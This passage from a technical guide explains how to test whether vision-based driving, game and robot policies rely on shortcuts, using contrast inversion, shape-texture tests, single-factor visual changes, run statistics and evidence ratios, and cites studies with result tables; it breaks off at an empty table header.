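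Their main experiment prevents a network from succeeding this way. They trained a network on ordinary images of all ten classes and negatives of nine, then tested it on negatives of the tenth, which it had seen only in ordinary images. They repeated this, leaving out the negatives of each class in turn. The table gives accuracy on negatives in per cent. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to keep their average and spread steady during training.

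| Network | No negatives in training | Negatives of the nine other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional, with batch normalisation | 28.3 | 97.7 |
| Digits, convolutional, without it | 12.2 | 0 |
| Digits, not convolutional, with batch normalisation | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, with batch normalisation | 38.7 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, without it | 21.4 | 15.6 |

The first row shows that a network which failed the plain test could learn to recognise shapes regardless of contrast, and could apply this to a digit it had never seen inverted. The zeros are just as informative, since guessing would score about 10 per cent. The training data contained no inverted images of the tenth class, so when that class was 7, the shortcut "an inverted digit is never a 7" always held in training. The networks that scored zero had probably learned it. The general rule and the shortcut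 therefore predict opposite results on this test.

The result for photographs is less impressive than it looks. The test used negatives of the training images, and the network misclassified about a quarter of them, although it classified all the ordinary versions correctly.

Training on a few inverted images can make a network worse at recognising other inverted images than training on none. When Hosseini and colleagues added 10 to 100 inverted letters to the training data, with separate labels for letters and digits, accuracy on inverted digits fell from 28.3 per cent to zero, probably because the network learned that inverted images are letters. With 10,000 ordinary and inverted letters, accuracy reached 99 per cent.

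A developer could run the same experiment on a steering network by inverting the contrast of some training frames from straight roads and right-hand bends, but none from left-hand bends. If the network then steered correctly on inverted left-hand bends, it would have learned to ignore the direction of contrast in general. If it steered straight ahead or to the right, it might have learned that inverted roads never bend left. The experiment requires training a new network, so it shows what a given design and training method can learn, not which rule an existing policy follows.

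### Colour-inverted Pong

Inversion can also ruin a policy's play without showing what rule the policy follows. Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018), in *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, trained an agent on Pong for 10 million frames with DQN, one of the algorithms in the frozen-opponent test. With the screen's colours inverted, the agent averaged −20.9 over ten games (the worst possible score is −21). With random noise added to the normal screen, it averaged −15.9. Unlike flipping the screen, inversion leaves the ball and paddles in their usual places, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the low score.

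If the network could no longer detect either the ball or the opponent's paddle after inversion, the agent would play this badly whichever one it followed. Inversion therefore can't show which object the agent follows, as freezing the opponent does.

Hsu and colleagues also trained the agent further on the inverted game, and it learned more slowly than a network starting from random weights. Shang and colleagues point out that training can't adjust a rectified filter that never responds. If inversion stopped many of the filters from responding, this may partly explain the slow learning. When Hsu and colleagues instead inverted 30 per cent of the frames during the original training, the agent handled inverted Pong well and still played the normal game.

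### A sound rule that depends on contrast

Road markings are nearly always brighter than the road. A network could detect bright lines on a dark surface, measure the car's offset and heading from them, and apply the lane-keeping law correctly. It would fail on inverted frames, but its cue is not a shortcut, because the brightness of road paint is reliably linked to the task. Ignoring the direction of contrast might make the network drive worse, because dark lines on a real road are often tar seams, skid marks or shadows. Inversion turns a tar seam into a bright line, so a network that follows the seam in an inverted frame is still applying its rule correctly.

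The bright-paint rule in the earlier table of predictions can therefore be sound, even though it works in fewer conditions than a rule based on lane-edge geometry. Its failure under inversion matters if someone has claimed that the policy also works on pale concrete with dark markings, but it matters much less for driving on ordinary roads.

The tester can invert the contrast of the road and the scenery separately to find out which one causes a failure. This could reveal, for example, a network that recognises the hedge as a dark band beside the road.

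| Candidate | Road and markings inverted | Surroundings inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-edge geometry | steers correctly | steers correctly |
| Bright paint on dark road | unreliable | steers correctly |
| Dark hedge beside the road | steers correctly | unreliable |

Inverting the whole frame would make the last two candidates fail in the same way. Inverting the road and its surroundings separately distinguishes them, but it also changes the contrast at the edge of the road. A network that uses that edge could react to the change in both columns.

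Another useful variant is to invert the image gradually. Mixing an image with its negative in the proportion a gives

(1 − a)x + a(1 − x) = a + (1 − 2a)x

At a = 0.5 the whole picture is the same grey. At a = 0.25 and a = 0.75 it has half its original contrast, but at 0.75 light and dark are swapped. If a network steers well at 0.25 and badly at 0.75, weak contrast alone can't explain the failure. The two pictures still differ in average brightness unless the original averages 0.5, so the tester should also try brightening the picture without inverting it.

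### Shape against texture

Texture is the fine pattern of a surface, such as the grain of tarmac or the leaves of a hedge. A network can learn to recognise an object by its texture and ignore its outline. The best-known test for this is the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. They used an image generator to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. A classifier that answered "aeroplane" had used shape, and one that answered "clock" had used texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, favoured texture, while people favoured shape. Many researchers concluded that such networks have an inherent bias towards texture.

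Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the added textures also included colours and pieces of outline, so a "clock" answer need not have come from texture. The generator applied the texture to the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the image than shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

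In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

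| Classifier | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed from images, but little more than a quarter when the parts of objects were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled ResNet50's score on the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the weakness does not come from the network's design alone.

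The comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair. By the paper's measures, a smoothing filter with almost the same settings left 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. The networks might have done worse on the filtered images if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network regardless of the missing outlines. The results are good evidence against the claim that convolutional networks need fine texture to recognise everyday objects, but weaker evidence about which cue matters more.

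Which features a network relies on also depends on the images it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance on all five datasets. On most of their medical datasets, removing colour reduced performance the most. A tester therefore can't assume that a steering network uses texture in the same way as a classifier of everyday objects, even if the two have the same architecture.

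### Preference and dependence

A conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues point to different answers, but not whether the network depends on that cue. For example, a classifier that gives texture a weight of 0.51 and shape a weight of 0.49 will follow texture in every evenly matched conflict. It will look completely biased towards texture, but it may still recognise every object by its shape when the texture is removed.

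Steering angles reveal more than forced choices because they can show a compromise. Suppose a network estimates its offset as

0.7 × offset measured from the lines + 0.3 × offset measured from the hedge

If the tester moves the hedge 0.5 m sideways in the image and leaves the lines alone, the steering changes by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015 rad. This shows the hedge's weight when both cues are visible, but not how the network steers when the hedge is missing. It might rely entirely on the lines and steer as before, or it might treat the missing hedge as an offset of zero and correct its position only 70 per cent as strongly.

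A network could also depend on the hedge even if it follows the lines when the two conflict. It might use the hedge only to work out roughly where in the image to look for the lines. Moving the hedge slightly would then have no effect, so the network would seem to ignore it in the conflict test, but the network could not find the lane if the hedge were removed.

Conflict and removal tests correspond to different risks on the road. A policy that steers by a hedge may meet a street where the hedge stands closer to the lane, which is a conflict, or a street with no hedge, which is a removal. A tester who suspects that a policy relies on a particular cue should try both tests. Replacing the background behind a robot arm usually counts as a removal, because the new background takes away a familiar cue without indicating a different action.

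### One visual factor at a time

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) ran similar controlled tests on policies that act, rather than on classifiers that only label pictures. They built a simple video game in which a character runs to the right and jumps over gaps and obstacles. The tester can change the background, the lighting or the character's appearance without changing the physics or the rewards. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the two settings in each pair differ in a single visual factor.

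Their central theorem concerns policies without a memory. Let s be the true state of the game, such as the character's position and speed. The game draws an image of s, and the policy chooses an action from that image. Averaging over the images that a given visual setting can produce gives

P(action | s) = Σ P(image | s) × P(action | image)

where the sum runs over all images. This is a policy in its own right, which maps states directly to actions. The theorem states that playing from images has exactly the same distribution of states, actions and scores as playing with this state-based policy. A new visual setting can therefore affect the result only by changing what the agent does in each state. For example, suppose the agent jumps 95 per cent of the time at the edge of a gap on a black background, but 10 per cent of the time on a purple one. On purple it will do exactly as well as an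 agent that can't see the background and jumps at 10 per cent of gaps.

In lane keeping, the state is the car's offset and heading and the curvature of the road. The tester can plot steering against offset before and after a change of texture to see whether the gain has fallen, the whole line has shifted or the relation has disappeared. The theorem doesn't explain why the actions changed. The network may no longer detect the lane, or it may have been relying on the scenery. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with memory, whose actions depend on earlier images as well.

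Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for each pair with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The next table shows the results averaged within each group of visual factors. Success means covering nearly the whole course.

| Factor changed | Pairs | Success, training look | Success, new look | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
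| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Colour of the course | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

When the course was given a new colour, agents travelled only 4 per cent less far, but their success rate fell by almost two thirds, so measuring distance alone would have hidden most of the damage. The success rates with the changed appearance are also optimistic, because each is the highest the agent reached at any point in training. A developer who had to choose one version of the agent without seeing the test results would often get a lower success rate.

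Agents trained on more varied backgrounds did much better on new ones. When agents were trained on a black background, success fell from 0.90 to 0.07 on a purple one. With training on red, green and blue backgrounds, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.65 on three new colours, and agents trained on three background photographs did equally well on a fourth. Removing all colour cut success from 1.00 to 0.02 for game agents that had seen only one colour scheme. The same change had reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers, whose training images show objects in many colours, by less than a tenth.

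An agent that holds down "right" and "jump" and ignores the screen succeeds 59 per cent of the time. Like the constant turn, it passes every test of visual invariance. The trained agents' average success in the new look was below 59 per cent in five of the six groups, so success rates alone would make the blind agent look more robust than the trained ones. Rewards reveal the difference, because the game deducts points for jumping. The blind agent's average reward was about −5,000, while the trained agents' group averages stayed above −1,000 even in the new look.

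The order of the rows is not a general ranking of difficulty. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial with the same kind of agent, one row rests on a single pair, and a strong colour filter and a mild change of background can't be measured on a common scale. A larger loss may only reflect a larger change to the image, as with shape and texture in photographs.

On the hardest pairs, an augmentation that covered random parts of the training images with blocks of colour raised success from 0.04 to 0.23 under four moving lights, but only from 0.01 to 0.03 when every hue changed to its opposite. Agents trained on randomly cropped and resized images never learned the game, probably because they need exact positions on the screen to time their jumps. Cropping and resizing could also harm a lane-following network if the developer left the steering labels unchanged, because cropping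 can shift the lane in the image.

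## Running the tests and scoring them

Before looking at any results, a tester should decide what counts as a pass, how many runs to make and whether to let the policy drive, because these choices can change the verdict.

### The order of work

The first step is to freeze the policy's weights and everything between the camera and the network. Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, tested steering networks in a real car on Estonian rally tracks and twice changed the input by accident. In one session the software swapped the red and blue channels, and the camera networks drove clearly worse. In another the lidar sat at the front of the roof instead of the centre, and the lidar networks needed a human intervention every 250 to 600 m, compared with every 2,800 m or more before. Moving the edge of the cropped image by a single pixel also changed the car's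 position on the road. If a change like this happens between the normal runs and the altered ones, the tester will mistake its effect for that of the intended alteration.

Next, the tester adds the number of runs and a pass mark to the written predictions. For example, the car might have to complete at least 90 per cent of mirrored laps. Choosing the pass mark after the runs gives the tester too much freedom, because the tolerance alone can decide the result, as it did in *DeepTest*.

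The next step is to run the baseline, using unaltered images under the same conditions as the training data. Those conditions are easy to get wrong. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained a robot arm to put a ball in a basket under about 500 lux and tested it in a room with 117 to 394 lux. One group of policies moved the arm from its rest position in 2 of 50 runs in the dim room, but in 16 of 50 under brighter light. A tester who used the dim room for the baseline would have unknowingly included the effect of low light in it.

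The next tests apply one alteration at a time, each at several strengths. Combinations come last because when a policy fails under one, it isn't clear which alteration caused the failure. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, used this design on two simulated robot tasks. They varied surfaces, lighting, distracting objects and a cloth patch under the objects, each at four strengths, and also tested six combinations. The table gives average success in per cent, from 100 runs per condition.

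| Task | Unaltered | Surfaces | Lighting | Distractors | Cloth | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube between arms | 96 | 9 | 44 | 33 | 22 | 39 |
| Stacking cubes | 90 | 71 | 57 | 0 | 41 | 3 |

New surfaces made the first policy fail almost completely but did little harm to the second, which failed completely when distractors were added. In the first task, the combinations of changes did less damage than three of the four single changes. As with night driving in cities, the tester can't predict the effect of a combination by adding up the effects of each change.

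### What each kind of score measures

An open-loop test measures whether the policy chooses the right action in situations the human driver reached. It takes little compute and lets the tester compare the policy's steering on the same frame before and after an alteration. A closed-loop test measures whether the policy can cope with the situations its own actions lead to.

Small errors can compound in a closed loop. Aidla (2022), in *Comparing Output Modalities in End-to-End Driving*, describes how a car drifts off the human's path into views that the training data barely covers, where the network makes further mistakes. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) contains a simple model of this. The policy errs at each step with probability ε, and every error raises that probability by k. The expected error rate then grows by a factor of 1 + k per step, until it nears its ceiling of 1. With ε =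 0.01 and k = 0.02, an open-loop test leads one to expect 1 error in 100 steps, but the model gives

0.01 × (1.02¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.02 ≈ 3.1 errors

The model leaves out recovery, and a policy that follows the lane-keeping law does recover. Suppose two networks both steer 0.01 rad too far left on every frame of a straight road, recorded by a driver who kept to the centre. Their open-loop scores are identical. The first follows the law, so it settles 0.1 m left of centre, as in the mirror test. The second ignores the car's position. At 10 m/s, with 2.7 m between the axles, its offset after t seconds is

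½ × (10²/2.7) × 0.01 × t² ≈ 0.19 t² metres

After 3 seconds the car is 1.7 m from the centre and leaving the lane. Codevilla, López and colleagues write in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that a lasting bias to one side inevitably ends in a crash. This is true of the second network but not the first. An open-loop test can distinguish the two networks only if it includes frames from off-centre positions.

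### How well recorded frames predict driving

Codevilla and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of steering error with driving success. They trained 45 networks and, at several stages of training, measured their steering errors and the share of trips they completed in the CARLA simulator, in an unfamiliar town and weather. The correlation was 0.39 for frames from a forward camera during normal driving. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they also included side cameras. They left out the half of the networks with the largest errors, and narrowing the range tends to weaken a correlation. Still, two networks with similar errors drove very differently. One completed most trips, while the other crashed on every one, usually by mistiming a turn or turning the wrong way.

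Later work has mostly confirmed that the link between offline error and driving success is weak. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a driving network on longer CARLA routes with more traffic. Two error measures that correlated at about 0.65 with success in the 2018 study correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with a score that also penalises collisions and other infractions. Weighting each error by the network's own uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.69. Many of the variants were the same network with some units randomly switched off, so the set amounts to far fewer than 82 independent cases.

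Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for newer systems. Among seven of them, the distance between planned and human paths had a reported rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score, though the values they list give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. An open-loop score that measures progress and checks whether the car collides or leaves the road correlated much more strongly with the closed-loop score, at 0.90 for eight systems. But a very cautious system came third on that open-loop score and fifth in closed-loop driving, where the simulator penalised it for being slow.

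In Cowling's tests of five groups of policies on a robot arm, the group with the lowest error on held-back demonstrations succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs, because the arm never moved in 96 per cent of all its runs. Held-back demonstrations can't reveal this fault because the person always moved the arm, and a policy that never moves it even scores well on the idle frames at the start. For another type of policy, error predicted success well (a rank correlation of −0.81) once Cowling counted only the runs in which the arm started moving. Testers should therefore report how often the arm starts moving separately from how often it succeeds.

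Recorded frames can be more informative when the task is narrow. Tampuu and colleagues compared 17 test drives on one track and found a correlation of −0.76 between steering error and the distance driven per intervention. The drives with swapped colours and a displaced lidar probably strengthened the correlation by widening the range of driving performance. Closed-loop simulation can predict real-world performance better than recorded frames. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a comparison of six versions of a robot policy in which success in a visually matched simulator had a correlation of 0.924 with real success, while open-loop action error had a correlation of only 0.308.

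Most of these studies rank different policies, whereas a tester looking for a shortcut compares how one policy behaves on original and altered inputs. Open-loop tests work well for showing whether an alteration changes the steering, but only a closed-loop test shows whether that change matters, so the tester needs both.

### What an average hides

Suppose 90 per cent of frames show straight road and need 0 degrees of steering, while 10 per cent show bends, half to the left and half to the right, and need 10 degrees. A policy that never steers is wrong by 10 degrees on the bends, so its mean absolute error is only 1 degree. The table compares this policy with three others.

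| Policy | Mean error, all frames | Mean error, bends | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never steers | 1° | 10° | 0 |
| Steers half as much as needed | 0.5° | 5° | 0.5 |
| Always 1° too far left | 1° | 1° | 1 |
| 1° off, to a random side | 1° | 1° | about 1 |

The policy that takes every bend at half the angle has the lowest mean error of the four. Codevilla and colleagues also found, in real recordings, that an overall score can hide poor performance on turns. A network that chose between going straight, stopping, turning left and turning right was correct on 78 per cent of all frames but only 32 per cent of turns. A better network scored almost the same on straight driving (90.4 against 90.0 per cent) but 51 per cent on turns. The tester should therefore score bends separately.

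Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, did something similar for robot arms by scoring only the moments that decide the outcome, such as the grasp. Together with some smoothing and realignment of the actions, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87 across 27 policies. It did not strengthen the correlation when the background and table had new textures (−0.66, versus −0.68 for the ordinary error), partly because many policies then hardly ever succeeded.

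To get the slope in the last column, the tester plots the policy's steering against the predicted steering and fits a straight line. A slope of 1 means that the policy responds as strongly as the rule requires, 0 means that it doesn't respond, and −1 means that it steers just as strongly in the wrong direction. The line's height at zero shows any constant bias, and the scatter around the line shows erratic steering. For a mirrored frame, the predicted value should be the human's angle with its sign reversed. If the tester used the network's own reversed output instead, a policy that always turns by the same amount would have the same predicted value on every frame, and the slope would be undefined. Human angles also contain random variation that a good network won't reproduce, so the tester should compare the slope on altered frames with the slope on the originals.

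### How many runs

Suppose a car completes 20 of 20 normal runs and 18 of 20 mirrored ones. The 95 per cent interval for the mirrored success rate, by Wilson's method, runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. Even 20 of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 84 per cent. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the failures at least this unevenly. If the two failures fell at random among the 40 runs, both would be mirrored runs with probability (20 × 19)/(40 × 39) = 0.24, and both would be normal runs equally often. The p-value is therefore 0.49, so the result is not evidence of either a difference or equality. With 20 runs of each kind and a perfect baseline, p falls below 0.05 only if at least five mirrored runs fail. To detect a fall from 100 to 90 per cent, the tester would need about 60 runs of each kind.

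Pairing the runs can make a difference easier to detect. The tester starts each mirrored run from the mirror image of a normal run's starting position, with the same traffic and weather, and compares only the pairs with different outcomes. If 12 of 20 normal runs and 6 of 20 mirrored runs succeed, Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.11. But if six pairs succeeded only in the normal version and none only in the mirrored one, the chance of all six going the same way if mirroring had no effect is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03.

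The tester should score each drive and compare the drives, because neighbouring frames are not separate pieces of evidence. Ten minutes of driving at ten frames per second yields 6,000 frames, but most are near-copies of the ones before. Results from one network also may not apply to another trained the same way. Cowling trained four copies of a policy on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, and the four copies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs.

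Testing many alterations makes false alarms more likely. With 22 independent conditions and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²² = 68 per cent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0023. With 20 runs per condition and a perfect baseline, success would then have to fall to 11 of 20 or lower to count as a significant drop. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/22, the next with 0.05/21 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The tester can also name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

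A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a result, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the runs. In Cowling's study, two policies trained with averaged weights started in 12 of 20 runs, while two trained without averaging started in 2 of 20 (p = 0.002). Cowling did not attribute the difference to averaging, because the policies came from separate training runs and were tested on different days. Alternating normal and altered runs on the same day keeps differences between days from affecting the comparison.

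### Finding the sensitive conditions offline

Closed-loop runs are expensive, so it helps to know which alterations deserve them. D'urso and colleagues propose an offline audit. They alter the image in ways that leave the correct action unchanged and measure how far the policy's action moves:

action drift = average of ‖N(action on altered frame) − N(action on original frame)‖

N rescales each component of the action by its statistics in the training data, so that a joint with a wide range doesn't dominate. The bars denote the length of the difference. The audit doesn't need new runs or a record of successes, and computing the drift for the set of altered frames took about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

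Across the conditions, the rank correlation between drift and failure was 0.88 for passing the cube and 0.95 for stacking. These correlations are much higher than most of those for driving, but the ranking was easier because the audit compared conditions for a single policy, and their failure rates differed enormously. The audit doesn't show that a policy with less drift is better, since a constant-turn policy has no drift.

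D'urso and colleagues also warn that a large drift may be a valid alternative action or an error the policy can recover from, while a small drift may compound over time. For policies with random outputs, they advise averaging over several samples. The audit covers only invariances, but a tester could extend it to mirrored inputs by mirroring one of the two actions before comparing them.

### Checking a whole range at once

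Testing a policy at 80 and 60 per cent brightness does not show how it behaves at 70 per cent. Formal verification uses a calculation that covers every value in a range instead of testing samples. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) applies this method to policies that act on images in a closed loop.

One method starts from a range of states, such as a robot arm at any angle between 40 and 45 degrees. It divides the picture into its moving parts and calculates, for each pixel, a lower and an upper bound that hold for every angle in the range. Passing these bounds through the network gives the lowest and highest action the network could choose. Combining the actions with the equations of motion gives a box that must contain every possible next state. The method then repeats the calculation from that box.

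In lane keeping, the same kind of calculation could prove that a network steers right at every offset between 0.3 and 0.5 m to the left. The calculated bounds are usually wider than the true range of steering angles, so a failed proof is not evidence of a fault. For example, if the true angles lie between −0.09 and −0.01 rad but the calculated bounds are −0.12 and +0.02 rad, the proof fails even though the network steers correctly.

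Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, with images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step. The boxes grew looser with every step and tended to be looser for larger images. The method also needs exact equations of motion and a scene that divides neatly into parts, which are available in a simulator but not on a real street.

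Their experiments cover movement and rotation, but their general definition also includes changes in brightness and contrast, where each pixel value p becomes ψp + φ. Gradual inversion has this form, with ψ = 1 − 2a and φ = a, so a tester could in principle check every step from the original picture towards its negative. Mirroring has no intermediate steps, so the useful range for a mirror test is the set of lane positions and headings over which the steering should reverse.

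## What a pass shows

A network that passes the mirror test may follow the general lane-keeping rule, or it may produce the same steering angles in some other way. A pass supports the rule to the extent that networks following the rule are more likely to pass than networks using a shortcut. If a network that steers by a roadside hedge would pass just as often, the result gives no reason to prefer the rule over that shortcut.

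### The evidence ratio

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

odds on the rule after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass under the rule ÷ chance of a pass under the shortcut)

Suppose the tester thinks a network is equally likely to follow the lane-keeping rule or one particular shortcut. A network that follows the rule can still fail to find the lane in an altered image, so suppose it would pass with probability 0.8, and a network that follows the shortcut would pass with probability 0.2. A pass is then four times as likely under the rule as under the shortcut, which raises the probability of the rule from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose the training data included flipped images, so that a network without the rule would also pass a mirror test with probability 0.8. A pass is then equally likely either way, and the probability of the rule stays at 50 per cent.

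These pass rates are illustrative. A tester could estimate real ones by training some networks on steering angles calculated from the lane and others on angles calculated from the hedge, then counting how many of each pass. The training roads would have to be ones where the two angles differ.

When there are several possible explanations for a policy's steering, a pass changes the odds between any two by the ratio of their chances of passing. Suppose the policy may be following lane-edge geometry, making a constant turn or following roadside scenery, and each explanation has a probability of one third. If their chances of passing the mirror test are 0.8, 0 and 0.8, a pass eliminates the constant turn and leaves the other two at 50 per cent each. If lane-edge geometry has a 0.8 chance of passing the night test and roadside scenery has a 0.2 chance, a pass there raises lane-edge geometry to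 80 per cent. A second mirror test on new frames would have left the two equal. Ratios from different tests multiply only if the tests are independent, so a pass at 50 per cent brightness adds little to a pass at 60 per cent. The final probabilities also cover only the explanations the tester listed.

### Alterations in the training data

The way to check for augmentation is to read the training code and the description of the data, including those of any pretrained part. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) compared four pretrained image networks and found that SimCLR's features changed least when the picture was mirrored. SimCLR's training had explicitly rewarded similar features for a picture and its mirror image. A policy built on such a network could inherit the effects of flipping even if its developer never flipped a frame.

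A large improvement after augmentation can be hard to interpret. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered simulated tabletop tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera or changing the light, then trained one robot policy further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. But the camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees, so the policy may just have learned to work from nearby viewpoints. The extra training left out one alteration, a new starting pose for the arm, and the policy's success rate with that change rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

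Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, found similar limits in a robot policy's visual features. They measured the ratio of how much the features changed with a scene's appearance to how much they changed with the positions of objects in it. Training with varied textures and lighting cut this ratio from 0.216 to about 0.04 for changes in texture and lighting. For changes in the target object's colour, the same training left the ratio at about 0.16, and it fell to 0.05 only in policies trained with varied colours. These measurements come from one training run per task and condition. They suggest that if the training data includes darkened images, a tester should give more weight to an alteration it lacks, such as inverted contrast.

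### One rule or a separate response for each version

A network trained on flipped images may have learned one rule for both versions of a road, or it may have learned separate responses for each, like the network that learned digits and their negatives as different things. Either network would pass a mirror test on familiar roads, but separately learned responses can become inconsistent on unfamiliar ones.

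Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, studied this with handwritten digits rotated in steps of 90 degrees. One of their networks used the same first-layer weights for every orientation, which made it invariant by design. The others had to learn invariance from rotated training images, and one of these was also penalized whenever its output changed with the rotation. For each network, Moskalev and colleagues made importance maps of a digit in all four orientations, rotated the maps upright and measured how similar they were.

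| Network | Accuracy | Similarity of importance maps |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant by design | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Rotated training images | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Rotated training images and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 |

The first two networks were almost equally accurate, but the second relied on different parts of a digit in each orientation. When the team gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, the second network's invariance deteriorated quickly, while the other two networks stayed invariant. The penalty made the network less sensitive to changes of every kind, which may be why its accuracy fell. These were small networks without convolutional layers, so the figures may not apply to a modern driving policy.

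Kvinge and colleagues found something similar in convolutional networks. All the networks trained on rotated digits exceeded 98 per cent accuracy, but their layers did not become more equivariant during training. The invariance appeared only near the output and carried over slightly to corrupted images. Untrained networks had the most stable outputs on unfamiliar images, but they hardly respond to any input and so resemble the zero-output policy of the mirror test.

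Later work is more favourable to augmentation. *SEIS* (2026) reports an equivariance score of about 0.62 in the deeper layers of a network trained with shifted, rotated and stretched images, compared with 0.45 without them. This need not conflict with the result from Kvinge and colleagues, who mainly looked for one simple form of equivariance, in which each channel of a layer rotates with the image. A network can represent rotation in other ways, though it may need more filters to do so. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network that learns from rotated images needs edge filters at many orientations, while one with built-in invariance needs a single filter.

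*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the average output of many separately trained networks is equivariant. With mirroring, training is as likely to produce a network that steers 1 degree too far left as one that steers 1 degree too far right, so the errors cancel in the average. But a car normally runs one network, and the paper notes that augmentation doesn't guarantee symmetry in a single trained model, particularly on unfamiliar data. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) extends the theory to a single trained model by combining augmentation with regularisation, a penalty added during training.

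To check for separate responses, the tester needs situations that rarely or never appeared in altered form during training. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues trained networks on handwritten Japanese characters, each rotated by a random angle. The most common character had 4,828 examples and the rarest had 5. The networks' outputs changed little when the team rotated common characters but much more when it rotated rare ones. The same trend appeared when every character had the same number of originals and common characters differed only in having more rotated copies, so the trend came largely from the variety of rotations.

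A driving network trained on night recordings of motorways but only daytime recordings of country lanes may have learned to ignore darkness only on motorways, so the tester should run the night test on country lanes. If the developer mirrored every training frame, the tester can mirror frames from a new kind of road and measure how much of the steering fails to reverse. A larger amount than on familiar roads suggests that the network learned separate responses to original and mirrored frames. Erratic steering on new roads would have the same effect, and the tester can check how erratic it is by comparing the steering on several nearly identical frames.

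### Tests that are too mild

If an alteration is so slight that any policy would pass, both pass rates are close to 1 and so is their ratio. Jiang and colleagues had this problem with a test that changed the brightness of the robot's camera images by up to 15 per cent and the colour balance by up to 10 per cent. A policy trained without any augmentation succeeded in 86.6 per cent of unaltered runs and 86.3 per cent of altered ones. Because that policy was hardly affected, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the test can't show whether augmentation made the other policies robust.

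The unaugmented policy served as a control here. Every test needs a control that ought to fail it, such as a network deliberately trained to steer by the scenery, and the tester should test that control before relying on a pass. If the control also passes, the alteration is too weak or leaves intact the cue that the network uses.

Testing the same alteration at several strengths also helps. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot policies with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. The table shows how much of its normal success each of three policies kept when the camera images had motion blur.

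| Policy | Mild blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
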